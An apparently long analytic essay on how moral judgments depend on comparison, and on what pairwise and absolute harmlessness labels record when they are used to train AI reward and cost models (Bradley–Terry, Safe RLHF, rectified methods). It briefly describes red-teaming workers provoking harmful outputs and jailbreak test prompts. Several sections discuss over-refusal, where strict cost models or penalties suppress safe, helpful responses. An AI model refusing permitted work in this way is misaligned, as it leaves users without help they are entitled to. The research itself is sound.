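Range-frequency theory would lead us to expect the opposite. A punch should look milder after a stabbing, just as Parducci's misdeeds looked milder among worse ones. Perhaps the results differ because people rating a long list don't visibly compare any two acts, while someone who gives the puncher a shorter sentence right after sentencing the stabber seems to imply that the punch was not so serious. People may avoid giving that impression even when they think the stabbing was much worse. If so, their condemnation of the punch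 is not a good measure of how bad they think it was.

### Three things that can move

When someone's verdict on an act changes with its company, three things could have changed. The act may seem worse or less bad to her than it did. Her line may have moved, so that she now forbids acts with a badness she used to allow. Or she may be using the answers differently, as when 80 means "very bad for a prank" to one person and "very bad" to another. Each study leaves some of these possibilities open:

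| Study | What people did | What could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parducci | Rated a misdeed among milder or worse ones | Perceived badness or use of the scale |
| Levari and colleagues | Approved or rejected proposals | Perceived badness or the line |
| *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* | Rated acts with or without a benchmark | Mainly use of the scale |
| *Reluctance to Downplay* | Condemned two wrongs in either order | Mainly what people were willing to express |

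The cruel-prank experiments come closest to isolating one of the three. Both methods used the same acts, and the absurd ranking disappeared when people had a benchmark, so probably no one really saw the prank as worse.

The ethics-board study avoids the problem of a stretched scale because reviewers can only approve or reject. But the meaning of a rejection can still change, since a reviewer who has approved everything for ten minutes may start to feel that she isn't doing her job and reject the next doubtful proposal for that reason. Even without this effect, a proposal can cross the line either because it has come to seem worse or because the line has moved.

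Research on color suggests that perception can change. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, participants judged how similar colors were without sorting them into categories, and the researchers turned these judgments into a map, much as Peterson did with acts. When 90 percent of the colors came from one category, the distances on the map changed, so participants seemed to see the colors differently as well as name them differently. Nobody has shown that this also happens with moral badness.

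Combining two of the methods would help show whether the line had moved or the proposals had come to seem worse. Students on the imaginary ethics board could approve or reject each proposal and also rate how bad it is compared with a benchmark, such as an experiment that deceives volunteers about its purpose. If unethical proposals became rare and students rejected more of the ambiguous ones while rating them the same as before, the line would have moved. If the ratings rose as well, the proposals would have come to seem worse. Magnitude estimation alone could not show whether the line had moved, because a prank rated twice as bad as stealing a wallet could be permitted or forbidden, depending on where the line is.

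### Is "immoral" like "big"?

Chituc thinks "immoral" depends on the comparison, as "big" does. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz, the linguists who compared moral words with "tall", thought it did not, because adding "for a miser" to "generous" doesn't change the standard. But the linguists asked whether a moral word applies to an act at all, whereas the cruel-prank experiments asked people to rate how immoral an act is. Someone can judge pranks and war crimes immoral by the same standard and still need to know what she is comparing them with before she can choose between a rating of 60 and 80.

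The ethics-board study is a harder case for the linguists because the yes-or-no verdict itself shifted, though the students acting as reviewers didn't intend it to. Someone who calls a child tall for a five-year-old knows that she has changed the standard, and will readily add that he isn't tall. The students were deciding whether researchers should be allowed to run an experiment, not whether it was acceptable compared with the rest of that afternoon's batch. A student who learned that she had rejected a proposal no worse than one she had approved earlier would probably want to change one of her answers, whereas someone who calls her dog big and her house small has nothing to correct.

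## What does a pairwise harmlessness label record?

The students on the imaginary ethics board judged whether each experiment was acceptable, so their answers changed when their standards did. A rater who only has to choose the more harmful of two responses doesn't have to decide whether either is acceptable, so her choice would stay the same if her standard of acceptability shifted. Companies that train AI assistants have relied heavily on such comparisons.

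### How raters compare responses

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of pairwise harmlessness labeling from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers paid online workers to chat with language models that offered two responses at each turn. In one version of the task, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, which the researchers call red teaming, workers tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

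The red-teaming task produced about 44,000 comparisons. Each conversation continued from the response the worker picked, so it tended to get worse as it went on. The researchers wanted workers to be able to fully trick the models, but they came to believe this had made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. They advised other developers to have workers steer conversations in the better direction.

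Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred one response, which is direct evidence of how far apart a single person judged the two to be. The researchers used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences. They weighted the remaining comparisons equally and included no ties. A worker who thought one response monstrous and the other merely rude therefore produced the same label as a worker who saw a modest difference.

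*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same procedure. Developers use the labels to train a reward model (which the paper calls a preference model) to give lower scores to more harmful responses, and can then use those scores to make an assistant safer.

More recent projects have changed the labeling format. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt, equivalent to six pairwise choices. The prompts covered subjects where people disagree about how an assistant should behave, so the rankings reflect more than judgments of harm. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the responses according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with those rankings about 80 percent of the time. One limitation OpenAI lists is that participants judged differences in isolation,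 without weighing one principle against another.

In *SHARD* (2026), people checked an AI model's comparisons of responses. Three workers judged each of 50 pairs, choosing the more harmless response or "Tie".

### From choices to scores

Training an assistant requires scores, and developers usually get them from choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the formula Thurstone used for crimes. Each response has a harm score h, and the chance that a rater picks A as more harmful than B depends only on the difference between their scores:

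> chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h(A) − h(B))))

The chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when they differ by one point, 88 percent when they differ by two and 95 percent when they differ by three.

Developers estimate the scores by training a reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each choice, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 if the response that the rater called more harmful scores one point higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

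According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this method assumes that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes that preferences come from a single score for each response, that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores, and that it doesn't matter who the rater is. Real preferences often violate these assumptions, according to the guide.

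Even if all of them held, the scores would lack a fixed point. Adding any constant c to both scores cancels out:

> (h(A) + c) − (h(B) + c) = h(A) − h(B)

The predicted chances and the penalty stay the same, so no number of comparisons between responses to that prompt could show which set of scores is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves this and warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure.

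The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, as if each prompt had its own thermometer with its zero in an unknown place. Comparisons within prompts therefore determine the gaps between responses to the same prompt, but not whether a response to one prompt is more harmful than a response to another. Doubling all the scores would double those gaps and turn a predicted 73 percent into 88 percent, which the raters' choices could contradict.

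When Bai and colleagues checked their reward model for gender bias, they noted that its scores are "not directly meaningful" and looked at differences between scores instead. When they compared several reward models, they added an offset to each model's scores so that all the models had the same average.

### Two harmless responses, two harmful ones

Suppose one user asks how to cope with a neighbor's barking dog and another asks how to get back at a coworker. The harm scores below are invented, and a score above 5 means the response is unacceptable.

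| Prompt | Less harmful response | More harmful response | Chance that a rater picks the second as more harmful | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barking dog | Wear earplugs (1) | Write the neighbor a note (2) | 73% | Both |
| Coworker | Delete the coworker's files (7) | Send the boss a forged email (8) | 73% | Neither |

Since 2 − 1 and 8 − 7 are both 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent, in both cases. A reward model that scored the second pair 1 and 2 would therefore fit the labels as well as one that scored it 7 and 8. Scores of 4.5 and 5.5 would also fit equally well, but under those scores deleting the files would be acceptable and forging the email would not.

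This matters when a system uses the scores to choose what to show a user. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes several responses and the system shows the one with the best score. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that that response may only be the least bad of many poor options. In their experiment, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32.

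Pairs with the same gap in quality can also differ in their value for training. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs of responses matched for the size of that gap but differing in overall quality. For example, a pair scoring 9 and 7 has the same gap as a pair scoring 3 and 1. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave results 9.35 points better overall on standard tests than training on the low-scoring ones. *AIR* suggests that poor responses may add noise. Sorting the pairs by quality required a separate score for each response, because comparisons alone don't show which pairs are good.

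Reward models seem to learn something about differences between prompts, though the method does not require it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the best 30 percent of responses to 378 prompts. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

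The researchers then subtracted from each response's score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the models had learned only from pairwise preferences, and their averages fell by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33. The constants in their scores therefore contained some information about which prompts had better responses, perhaps because one network scores every prompt and what it learns from one carries over to others.

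This is of limited help in drawing a line between safe and unsafe responses. The experiment measured helpfulness, not harm, and a model can correctly score one prompt's responses as generally better than another's without identifying which are acceptable. Comparisons are also a poor test of whether a model has learned these differences between prompts. In another experiment, a model trained only on differences within prompts ranked pairs correctly slightly more often than one that also learned each prompt's average rating (76.1 versus 75.3 percent), but the first model selected responses with a lower average rating.

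### Where the distances come from

As on Thurstone's crime scale, the distances come from disagreement between raters and each rater's own inconsistency, so a unanimous vote implies an infinite gap.

When raters are nearly unanimous, a small error in the rate a reward model learns can also greatly change its other predictions. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example, restated here in terms of harm. Raters call A more harmful than C in 99 percent of comparisons, and C more harmful than B in 2 percent. Two reward models learn the second rate exactly but miss the first by about one percentage point, one learning 99.99 percent and the other 98.01 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model then implies that raters will call A more harmful than B 99.5 percent of the time, and the second implies 50 percent, as if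 A and B were equally harmful.

Thurstone had 266 votes on each pair of crimes. In the red-teaming data, each pair came up in one worker's conversation, so a reward model has to estimate the rate by learning from similar pairs. This can work well. When Bai and colleagues tested a model trained on helpfulness comparisons, choices became more predictable as the score gap grew, almost exactly as the formula predicts. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. But the researchers agreed with their workers on only about 63 percent of a sample of comparisons, so the score gaps partly depend on who does the rating.

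Some of that disagreement may come from differing values as well as carelessness. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, asked the participants in OpenAI's project what a good response to each prompt should do or avoid, and used the answers to score responses. In a follow-up study, people preferred the higher-scoring response just over 60 percent of the time, and more often when the gap in scores was larger. Participants' criteria sometimes conflicted. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one asked the assistant to avoid moral or religious commentary, and another asked it to include the Islamic context. If raters split 60 to 40 over such a question, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses nearly equal scores, even if each rater thinks one is much better.

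Raters who think only in categories would give a different kind of result. Suppose a rater sorts responses into safe and unsafe and sees no differences within either group. Given one of each, she always picks the unsafe response as more harmful, which implies an infinite gap between them. Given two from the same group, she has to guess, so over many such pairs she picks each about half the time, which implies no gap.

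Raters who only sort responses into safe and unsafe can still, as a group, produce labels that seem to contain degrees. Suppose they draw the line in different places, and 46 percent of them think that forging the email is unsafe but deleting the files is safe. The other 54 percent put both responses in the same category and guess, so half of them pick the forged email as more harmful. That makes 46 + 27 = 73 percent, the same as for raters who all think the forgery is one point worse. Ryazanov and colleagues had the same problem with their averages, where people with different thresholds looked like people weighing lives. The votes alone can't show whether raters judge harm by degree or by category.

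### When neither response is worse

The rater who sees the earplugs and the note to the neighbor may think both are fine. If she has to choose, she may pick at random or for a reason unrelated to harm. Suppose 80 percent of raters call the note more harmful because it sounds a little unfriendly. The implied gap is 1.39 points, which is larger than the gap between deleting a coworker's files and forging an email, even though no rater thinks the note would harm anyone.

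Raters' instructions can affect such choices. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic project, the researchers told workers to prefer thoughtfully harmless responses over evasively harmless ones. They suspected that this instruction had lowered the scores of an earlier assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless. An evasive refusal and a thoughtful one may be equally safe, so the preference between them is partly about manners or usefulness, but the reward model learns it as a difference in harm.

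Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict as reasons someone might be unable to choose. A person might be indifferent if a runaway trolley will destroy either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but conflicted if it will kill either her mother or 1,000 strangers. In both cases, a forced choice produces a label that looks like any other. A conflicted person may also pick arbitrarily and answer differently the next time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this inconsistency implies that the options are close in value, but her mother and the 1,000 strangers may instead be hard to compare.

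Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision in different ways, such as at random or with a bias, while a program tried to learn their preferences. Forcing a choice made the program much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the program needed considerably fewer questions. The gain could be different for comparisons of AI responses, because these results come from simulated people making simple decisions with known features.

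A single comparison cannot record some principles. For example, someone may want a rule to avoid harming one group more often than another, but whether a particular choice respects this depends on what the rule does in other cases.

### Whom should a self-driving car save?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) shows how much a forced choice can matter. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website to imagine a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone, and to choose which of two groups should die. The groups differed in features such as number, age, gender and social status. The researchers collected 40 million decisions from more than 2 million people. They reported strong preferences for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, and a weaker preference for sparing women over men.

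Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that people who wanted the car to ignore gender had no way to say so. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions. One group had to choose which people the car should kill, and the other could also choose to treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7 percent chose to save women over men, while 97.9 percent of the second group chose equal treatment.

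If the forced choices were pairwise labels, the Bradley–Terry model would put saving men and saving women almost two points apart. Yet nearly everyone who was given a third option wanted gender to make no difference. A high percentage shows that people lean the same way when they have to choose, but they may not think the difference matters. As Bigman and Gray point out, forcing people to choose between Black and white victims might reveal racial bias, but it wouldn't show that people want cars to be racist.

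In a reply, Awad and colleagues noted that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. Someone could equally well have described the third option as killing children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had run a second study with 843 people, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Equal treatment became less popular, by at least 16 percentage points for half of the questions, according to Awad and colleagues. But 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7 percent wanted it to ignore status. The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1 percent wanted to spare people who were crossing legally.

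The reply also argued that people could have expressed a preference for equality by ignoring a feature when they chose. Each dilemma varied at least two features, so someone who thought age irrelevant could have decided on another basis, and age would then have made no difference over millions of decisions. The point is fair for the Moral Machine, but it doesn't apply to a rater comparing two equally harmless responses, because the reward model can't distinguish a choice she made for some other reason from a judgment that one response is less harmful.

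Awad and colleagues then reported unpublished data from the original website. After making their decisions, 585,531 users set sliders to show how much each feature should count, and the middle position meant treating both groups equally. The middle was the most common position for gender and physical fitness. Most users still favored the young over the old, whereas about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted to treat children and elderly people equally. Social status was the only feature where the sliders clearly contradicted the forced choices, which had favored people of high status.

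The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of users suggests, because each one started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, and that starting point may have pulled the answer toward it. Even so, both teams' data support equal treatment for gender and status, while the result for age depends on how the researchers ask.

### Adding "neither"

A tie option, like the one in *SHARD*, lets a rater record no difference between two responses. It doesn't show whether either response is acceptable, because two responses can tie at a score of 1 or a score of 8. Rho and Lee propose a different third option, rejecting every response. They give this option a score of zero and measure each response's score from there, so a positive score means the response is acceptable and a negative score means it is unacceptable.

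In the earlier example, with the line at 5, a response's score is 5 minus its harm. The earplugs get 4 and the note gets 3, while deleting the files gets −2 and forging the email gets −3. If raters choose the best option, the chance of each choice is e raised to its score, divided by the total for all three:

| Prompt | Less harmful response | More harmful response | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barking dog | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
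| Coworker | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% |

For both prompts, 73 percent of the raters who accept one of the responses still choose the less harmful one. But the share who reject both responses now differs between the prompts. Adding a constant to both responses' scores would change that share, so the constant is no longer arbitrary.

Rho and Lee let the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses differ from prompt to prompt, because people may tolerate small errors in a creative task but not in a factual question. A score of −2 therefore means two points below what raters accept for that prompt, and a response that scores −2 on another prompt may be more or less harmful. Their system, which could withhold a response if none was good enough, let through 70 percent fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-N sampling. They tested it on the sentiment of movie reviews, so the result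 is little evidence of how well raters would agree on the line for harm.

At least one public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already let raters mark a pair "Neither response is valid", but according to Rho and Lee, its creators used this label only to clean the data and left those pairs out of training.

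## What does an absolute safety label add?

Rho and Lee's "neither" option lets a rater reject both responses to a prompt at once. With absolute labels, she judges each response separately. She would probably mark the earplugs and the note to the neighbor safe, and mark deleting the coworker's files and forging an email unsafe.

These verdicts allow comparisons between prompts. The note is labeled safe and the forged email unsafe, so we know the email is worse without comparing them directly. But the verdicts don't rank responses within each class, so the forged email would get the same label as instructions for a massacre.

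Comparing across prompts also depends on raters using the same standard throughout. If a rater's standard drifted, as it did for the students on the imaginary ethics board, you couldn't tell from the labels.

### Pairs that span the line

Some developers collect a safe or unsafe label for each response in a pair, along with a judgment of which response is more harmful. If a rater labels one safe and the other unsafe, the labels already imply which is more harmful, so the comparison is needed to rank them only when both get the same label. Comparisons therefore add less when more pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response.

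*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes training a small language model, Alpaca-7B, for safety in three rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model is trained on scores learned from human judgments. On the test prompts, people marked 53.08 percent of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.45 percent after the third round.

Suppose a model writes two responses to each prompt independently, and a share p of all its responses is harmful. At most 2p(1 − p) of the pairs contain one harmful and one harmless response, and fewer if the harmful responses cluster on certain prompts. This limit is about 50 percent for the original model and under 5 percent for the trained model. As a model becomes safer, nearly all of its pairs consist of two harmless responses, so raters are mostly ranking responses they would allow.

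### A line drawn afterwards

Developers can also train a reward model on comparisons and choose a line later. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes this approach. Raters chose the better of two responses and also recorded how much better it was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Bai and colleagues had used such ratings only to discard weak preferences, but Meta put them into the training penalty:

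> penalty = −ln σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − m)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and m is a margin that grows with the difference the rater saw. Without a margin, a gap of one point gives a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 1, the same gap gives a loss of 0.69, the same as two equal scores would give without a margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. The scores then reflect each rater's own sense of distance as well as disagreement between raters. The safety model agreed with raters on 94.3 percent of the pairs they rated "significantly better", but on only 55.3 percent of those in the lowest category, where guessing would give 50 percent.

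A margin between two scores doesn't determine where the line between safe and unsafe falls, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves the margin unchanged. Meta's researchers chose the cut-off themselves, setting it at 0.15 on a safety score that runs from 0 to 1. During training, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score for any response below the cut-off and for every response to a prompt they had tagged as risky. On Meta's test data, 89 percent of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55 percent of all unsafe responses.

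Raising the cut-off would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. Part of the problem may be that a single cut-off treats scores from different prompts alike, although comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant added to that prompt's scores. The constants were not arbitrary, however. The reward models' scores matched three annotators' quality ratings well overall, on a scale from 1 to 7 and across a range of prompts.

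Meta also found that the safety model was more accurate when helpfulness data made up a tenth of its training data, especially on pairs where raters had judged both responses safe. This suggests that raters comparing two safe responses often choose the one that answers the question better.

### An imagined response on the line

Dai and colleagues instead used the line between safe and unsafe in training. Their raters first marked each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a well-organized answer. A rater can record that the second is more helpful and more harmful without deciding which matters more.

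The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the verdicts together, so that a higher cost means a more harmful response. To give the cost a fixed zero, they imagined that each prompt has a response lying exactly on the line between safe and unsafe. They treated an "unsafe" verdict as a comparison in which the rater calls the real response more harmful than the imagined one, and a "safe" verdict as the opposite. Nobody has to write the imagined response, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only its score, which is zero:

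> chance of an "unsafe" verdict = 1 / (1 + e^(−cost))

A response with a cost of −3 has a 5 percent chance of an "unsafe" verdict, and one with a cost of 2 has an 88 percent chance.

The penalty for a pair therefore has three terms. If A is the response that the rater called more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, the penalty is:

> −ln σ(cost of A − cost of B) − ln σ(s of A × cost of A) − ln σ(s of B × cost of B)

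The first term is the comparison. The other two are sign terms, which grow when a cost falls on the wrong side of zero.

In the earlier example, the line was at a harm score of 5, so subtracting 5 gives the earplugs a cost of −4 and the note a cost of −3. Their sign terms are 0.02 and 0.05, or about 0.07 together. Adding 5 to both costs makes them 1 and 2. The comparison term stays at 0.31, because the costs still differ by one point, but the sign terms rise to 1.31 and 2.13.

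| Pair and verdicts | Costs | Comparison term | Sign terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earplugs and note, both safe | −4 and −3 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| The same pair, shifted | 1 and 2 | 0.31 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| Deleted files and forged email, both unsafe | 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| The same pair, shifted | −2 and −1 | 0.31 | 3.44 | 3.75 |

With the sign terms, shifting the safe pair makes the penalty about ten times as large.

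In tests, the cost models matched the raters' safe or unsafe labels for 84.5 to 95.6 percent of responses, depending on the training round, but matched their rankings of pairs only 74 to 76 percent of the time. The difference is unsurprising, since many pairs are close and the raters agreed with one another on harmlessness only 66.5 percent of the time.

The comparisons still seem useful. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the score of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, the assistant's harmlessness improved much less, as judged by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They explain that comparisons provide the direction for training, while verdicts determine when to stop. When an assistant gives two unsafe answers, it can still learn from a comparison which is less bad, though a rater would reject both.

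A cost far below zero may mean only that raters were sure the response was safe. The sign term never quite reaches zero, so the model can always reduce the penalty for a clearly safe response by lowering its cost further. Going from −3 to −6, for example, cuts the term from 0.049 to 0.002. In the second and third rounds, the researchers added a small penalty on large scores, which limits this drift.

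### Do comparisons push harmless responses over the line?

When a rater compares two safe responses, the comparison term pushes the worse one's score up toward zero, while the sign term pushes it down. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparison terms outweigh the sign terms because there are more of them. Five responses to a prompt give ten possible pairs but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, and twenty responses give 190 pairs but only twenty labels.

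Their worked example has a very safe response with a fixed cost of −0.9 and a second response that raters also marked safe but always ranked as more harmful. If N is the number of comparisons and K the number of verdicts, the second response's best cost, C, satisfies:

> σ(C) = (N / K) × (1 − σ(C + 0.9))

With five responses, N/K is 2 and C comes out at about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side.

However, this calculation counts each verdict once per response. Dai and colleagues' formula includes two sign terms for every pair, so the number of verdicts grows with the number of comparisons. With one sign term for each comparison, N/K is 1 and C is −0.45, however many pairs there are. The second response would also settle below zero if −0.9 were replaced by any other negative cost. At zero, the sign term pushes the second response's cost down with a strength of 0.5, and a comparison with a safer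 response pushes it up with less than that.

A second example by Pandit and colleagues has a similar problem. Dai and colleagues' formula takes the more harmful response in each pair first, but Pandit and colleagues put the safe one first. They therefore calculate a penalty of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model had scored correctly, and conclude that the method penalizes correct scores. In the correct order, the penalty is about 0.44.

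The algebra therefore doesn't show that safe responses must cross the line. But it assumes that a model can assign any cost to any response, and a neural network scoring unfamiliar responses may still put safe ones on the wrong side. To test this, Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. They used both cost models to judge responses to 1,000 prompts, and human experts then checked the responses that each model had classified as safe.

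| Who wrote the responses | Which cost model judged them | Called safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF assistant | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF assistant | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF assistant | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF assistant | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 898 | 842 |

The older cost model's "safe" labels were correct more than 90 percent of the time, as were its rival's. But experts considered at least 714 of the first 1,000 responses safe, and the older model labeled no more than 12 percent of those as safe.

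An overly strict cost model could produce this result for reasons unrelated to comparisons. Pandit and colleagues also blame sensitivity to alarming words. In one of their examples, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the response refuses, calling social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The older model scored this refusal as unsafe.

They also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Human judges counted 179 correct refusals by the Safe RLHF assistant, while the older cost model's scores gave 14. Pressure from comparisons doesn't explain this gap well, because a refusal is usually the less harmful response in its pair, so comparisons should push its cost down.

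Other results suggest the opposite. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a cost model released by Dai and colleagues to judge a Safe RLHF assistant, and it rated 90.58 percent of the assistant's responses as safe. Pandit and colleagues' figure for a Safe RLHF assistant was 9.4 percent. Their prompts included many *jailbreaks*, which are written to get around a model's safety training, while Peng and colleagues took theirs from the Safe RLHF project's own data. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

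People compared the two assistants' responses to 1,172 prompts for harmlessness. They preferred Pandit and colleagues' assistant 677 times and the Safe RLHF assistant 455 times, with 40 ties. That is a real advantage, but Pandit and colleagues had changed both the cost model and the way training penalized harm, and they leave separating the two effects to future work. Their result also conflicts with Dai and colleagues' finding that a plain classifier worked less well than a cost model trained partly on comparisons. Each team was testing its own method against a competitor, so a comparison by a team with no method of its own would be stronger evidence than either.

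### Safe on average

Even when labels separate safe responses from unsafe ones, training may not require every response to be safe. Dai and colleagues' first formulation required every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They couldn't guarantee this for all possible responses, so they limited the average cost instead. Training rewards the assistant for helpfulness and subtracts the cost multiplied by a number, λ. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls when the average is below it. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

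Peng and colleagues call the resulting problem *safety compensation*. Suppose an assistant's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The second response is unsafe, but the average cost is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0. With the first-round settings, λ would fall from 1 to about 0.975, so training would penalize harm slightly less even though half of the responses were harmful. This pair would violate a limit of −3, but a pair with costs of −12 and 5 would satisfy it.

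Few people would accept this kind of compensation between acts. On the one-scale theory, stealing a car is forbidden no matter how many thank-you notes the thief sent that week. The compensation also depends on distances that the raters' verdicts do not record. Costs of −10 and −3 both mean "safe", and the seven-point difference may reflect only how sure the raters were, yet it is enough to offset a response with a cost of 5.

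Peng and colleagues started from an assistant whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average didn't make it safer. They then proposed counting every cost below zero as zero, so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. With this change, the pair with costs of −10 and 5 averages 2.5 instead of −2.5. The table compares this rectified method with Safe RLHF for two starting models.

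| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Responses on the safe side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified method | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Initial fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified method | −12.43 | 91.46% |

After Safe RLHF training, the Llama model's responses averaged almost seven points below the line, but 23 percent of them were above it, which the average alone would not show.

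The last column probably overstates how safe all the trained assistants are, since the cost model that judged them was also used to train them. The rectified Llama model still did better than the Safe RLHF model when GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set of prompts, but GPT-4 rated only 68.60 percent of its responses safe, compared with 45.91 percent of the Safe RLHF model's.

Pandit and colleagues' method also lets safe responses compensate for unsafe ones. It applies a penalty only when the average cost exceeds a threshold, and they acknowledge that this enforces safety on average and not for each response. Costs run from 0 to 1, so with a threshold of 0.5, a response at 0.05 and another at 0.90 average 0.475 and incur no penalty. Because no cost can fall below zero, a very safe response cannot offset as much as it can in Safe RLHF.

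### A price or a prohibition

Even when training penalizes each unsafe response, enough helpfulness can outweigh the penalty. If λ is 3, a response with a cost of 1 loses three points, and training can still favor it if it is more than three points more helpful than the safe alternative. A higher λ makes this less likely. When Pandit and colleagues set λ at 30, all of the assistant's responses stayed on the safe side, but many scored low on helpfulness because the penalty had also suppressed borderline responses that were safe and useful.

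OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that penalizes unsafe responses according to their severity. The method builds on training models to reason about written safety policies. Earlier training rewarded a model for refusing when it should, but this method bases the reward on the content of the response, whether or not the model refuses. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification that separates safe from unsafe responses. Responses that comply with the policy earn reward for being helpful.

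This is close to Hurka's picture of a line with wrongs of different seriousness beyond it. The method's penalties rise smoothly with severity. If they start near zero at the line, they resemble his gap view, which he thought too lenient on killing and lying. A developer who agreed with him could add a fixed penalty for any violation, however slight.

A true prohibition would rule out an unsafe response no matter how helpful it was. Peng and colleagues define such a standard, calling a model "critically safe" if every response it gives to every prompt in the data is within the safety limit. They consider finding such a model extremely difficult, if not impossible, and their own method only approximates it, using a penalty weight, λ, that can rise only to a fixed maximum. So a developer can hold an absolute rule and still have to train with a limited penalty. The assistant then learns to avoid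 unsafe responses because training penalizes them, and may still give one that seems valuable enough.

### What counts as unsafe

All of these methods take the verdicts as given, but "unsafe" could mean that a response is forbidden or that it is more harmful than some threshold. The definitions raters received suggest a third meaning.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety verdicts, from the same research group as Safe RLHF. Each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels, so the word "unsafe" covers a wide range of harm. Minor harm, for example, involves slight discomfort or a limited effect on society, breaks no law and needs no official response.

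| Category | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Sorting household waste incorrectly | Widespread pollution or destruction of ecosystems |
| Violence | A verbal argument | Ethnic cleansing |
| Public health | Cooking with stale ingredients | Releasing a virus that causes a pandemic |
| Insults | Using foul language | Defaming a social group until violence breaks out |

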